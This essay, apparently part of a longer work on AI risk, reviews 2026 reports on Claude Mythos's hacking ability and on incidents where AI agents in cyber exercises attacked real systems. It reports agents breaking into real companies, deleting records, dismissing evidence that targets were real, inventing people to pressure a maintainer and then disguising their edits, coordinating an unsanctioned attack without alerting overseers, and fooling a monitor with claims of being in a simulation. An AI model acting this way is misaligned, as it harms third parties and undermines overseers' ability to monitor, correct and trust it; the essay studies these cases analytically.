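Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. According to the announcement, the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had found thousands of serious ones. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

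An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to gain unauthorised access. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe the model's skill at developing exploits as a "step-change" and say it was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the release.

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

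The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge, because no remaining benchmark of that skill is difficult enough. Epoch instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had published. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and a more expensive search can find more flaws even with an older model. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and in judging which flaws matter.

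The British government's testers at AISI reached a similar view. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Bostrom's hacking superpower requires outdoing the opposing security experts, which nobody has shown Mythos Preview could do.

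More than 50 organisations changed how they worked because of Mythos's ability, without first having to decide whether the model was more intelligent than people. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, thought it probably was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he wrote in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that AI "doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model's hacking had crossed a threshold and that its other abilities did not seem similarly frightening, though nobody could be sure.

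Mythos Preview was good at more than hacking, however. It also had record scores on coding benchmarks, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to general skill at coding and reasoning. This is some evidence for Epoch's deep world, in which improving one ability improves others. It isn't strong evidence, because hacking is so close to programming that gains in one would probably carry over to the other even if neither improved negotiation.

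Mathematics offers a starker example of uneven ability. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That month, the best public models still miscounted objects in pictures. The size of a model's lead is also a poor guide to how dangerous that lead is. Mythos Preview was only months ahead of the trend, but its lead was in breaking into other people's computers.

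### Exercises that reached real systems

In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth, and in September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened in exercises in which a model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had configured the exercises wrongly and the connection was open. Anthropic describes the cases as follows:

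| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained them away |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Accepted them, but assumed the company was part of the exercise |
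| An internal research model | Broke into an outside system | Decided it was in a copy of the internet, then saw its mistake and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote, and it judged the behaviour misaligned in two ways. The models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task, which it calls recklessness.

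The case against Mythos 5 is based on experiments using the record of its run. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged about 1% of them.

The researchers also edited the record and let the model continue from just before it committed to its plan. As they added stronger signs that the target was real, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It abandoned that route only when the record included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time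 when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40% when placed three turns earlier.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four incidents, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. However, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise, so its candour depended on who it expected to read the answer. Anthropic was also judging its own models, though it has given METR, which evaluates AI systems, access to the transcripts for an independent investigation.

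Other cases gave more reason to worry about concealment. In AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve harmful code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that lasted several days. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often recognised that this was unrelated to their assignment, and that none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI.

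### A narrow goal and many means

Anthropic's incidents could be read as a narrow task carried out on the wrong target. The models had been told to break into something, and nobody had told them which systems were off limits. Attacking the wrong system is a serious mistake, but it is still the kind of work they were assigned. Opus 4.7 fits this reading well. It mistook a real company for its assigned target, and in reruns with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead much less often.

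It fits Mythos 5 less well. The model had to retrieve data from one target, but it spent most of its session trying to open accounts with outside services, and at one point it looked for money to pay for something it needed to open them. AISI's agent went further and tried to manipulate people. Deep Blue had no way to use anything outside the chess game, whereas these agents treated registration systems, money and human trust as parts of the problem. That is steering across domains in Yudkowsky's sense, even though the goal was as narrow as winning at Go.

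Müller and Cannon had asked why a machine able to widen its view that far would stop before recognising that hurting people matters. Mythos 5 did recognise this early in its run, when it wrote that publishing the software would be unacceptable if the repository were real. But in the same passage it wrote that it was fairly confident the internet it had reached was simulated. This supports Häggström's reply that an agent can have access to a moral consideration without that consideration governing what it does. It also suggests that Mythos 5 had several competing aims, rather than being a pure maximiser, which would not need an excuse.

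The search for money is a small instance of instrumental convergence, since the exercise gave money no value of its own, but it is not evidence that the model sought resources in general. Being blocked seems to have contributed, as in the office experiments, where agents took most of their shortcuts after the official route had failed. Some of AISI's prompts led agents to conclude wrongly that the task had no permitted solution. AISI says this cannot be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

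Uneven ability had opposite effects in these cases. AISI's agent needed a person's approval, and its plan failed when the maintainer refused, much as a plan in which every step must succeed fails at one weak step. Mythos 5 was bad at judging where it was, but this did not hold it back, because its methods worked equally well on real systems. Critics who expect gaps in ability to make machines safer have to specify which gaps, since a capable hacker that misjudges its surroundings is more dangerous than one that judges them correctly and stops.

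### Tasks with and without a check

Hacking and mathematics both have quick tests of success, such as whether an exploit opens a system or a proof passes a checker. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks like these and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI's 2026 successes in these two fields are weak evidence about abilities that have no quick test, such as long-term strategy.

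Their main evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. Each agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half its model budget unspent. When other AI systems reviewed the papers and pointed out faults, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failings.

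The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Both developers have since released stronger models. Grading two papers once also can't show that a gap is growing, because that requires measurements at different times. The researchers acknowledge the small sample and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

Agents may cope better with disorder than with the lack of a clear test of success, which complicates the division. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent got a phone app published in Apple's App Store, which meant dealing with forms, a privacy policy and Apple's reviewers. The process was messy, but the result was easy to check, because Apple either publishes an app or doesn't. Mythos 5's run was similar, with nearly 1,900 actions in unfamiliar surroundings and one definite thing to find.

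A takeover would include both kinds of task. An agent would know at once whether it had broken into a computer, but it might not learn whether its human allies were loyal, or whether its opponents had noticed it, until it was too late to change the plan.

The gap also matters for an intelligence explosion. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI made half of all research work a hundred times faster and left the other half unchanged, research would go only about twice as fast. They grant that these limits might prove easy to overcome, in which case they would expect dramatic returns.

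### Rates and scale

The incidents do not establish how often models act outside their assigned task. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do anything comparable. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from one hard exercise with some safety filters switched off. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use, where people don't ask Claude to attack anything.

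Searches can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search did with the fourth. One of the company's monitoring systems, when tried on the Mythos 5 record, flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's written claim to be in a simulation. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Known incidents may therefore underrepresent those in which the agent gave a persuasive justification.

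Experiments could measure how often models take harmful actions, but the rates may not reflect real use if a model recognizes that it is in a simulation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. Anthropic credits better training for the improvement and regrets omitting from Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains why newer models behave better.

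It is unclear whether such behaviour would scale to takeover. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity by one of the investigators of the OpenAI case, calls that case a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Of all these events, the coordination among the agents in that case came closest to Karnofsky's population of cooperating copies. But a takeover needs agents that keep going after the task is done, or that seek control for some longer purpose, and the incidents contain little evidence either way. The Mythos 5 session timed out while the model was preparing another harmful package, so we don't know what it would have done with its access after finding the data.
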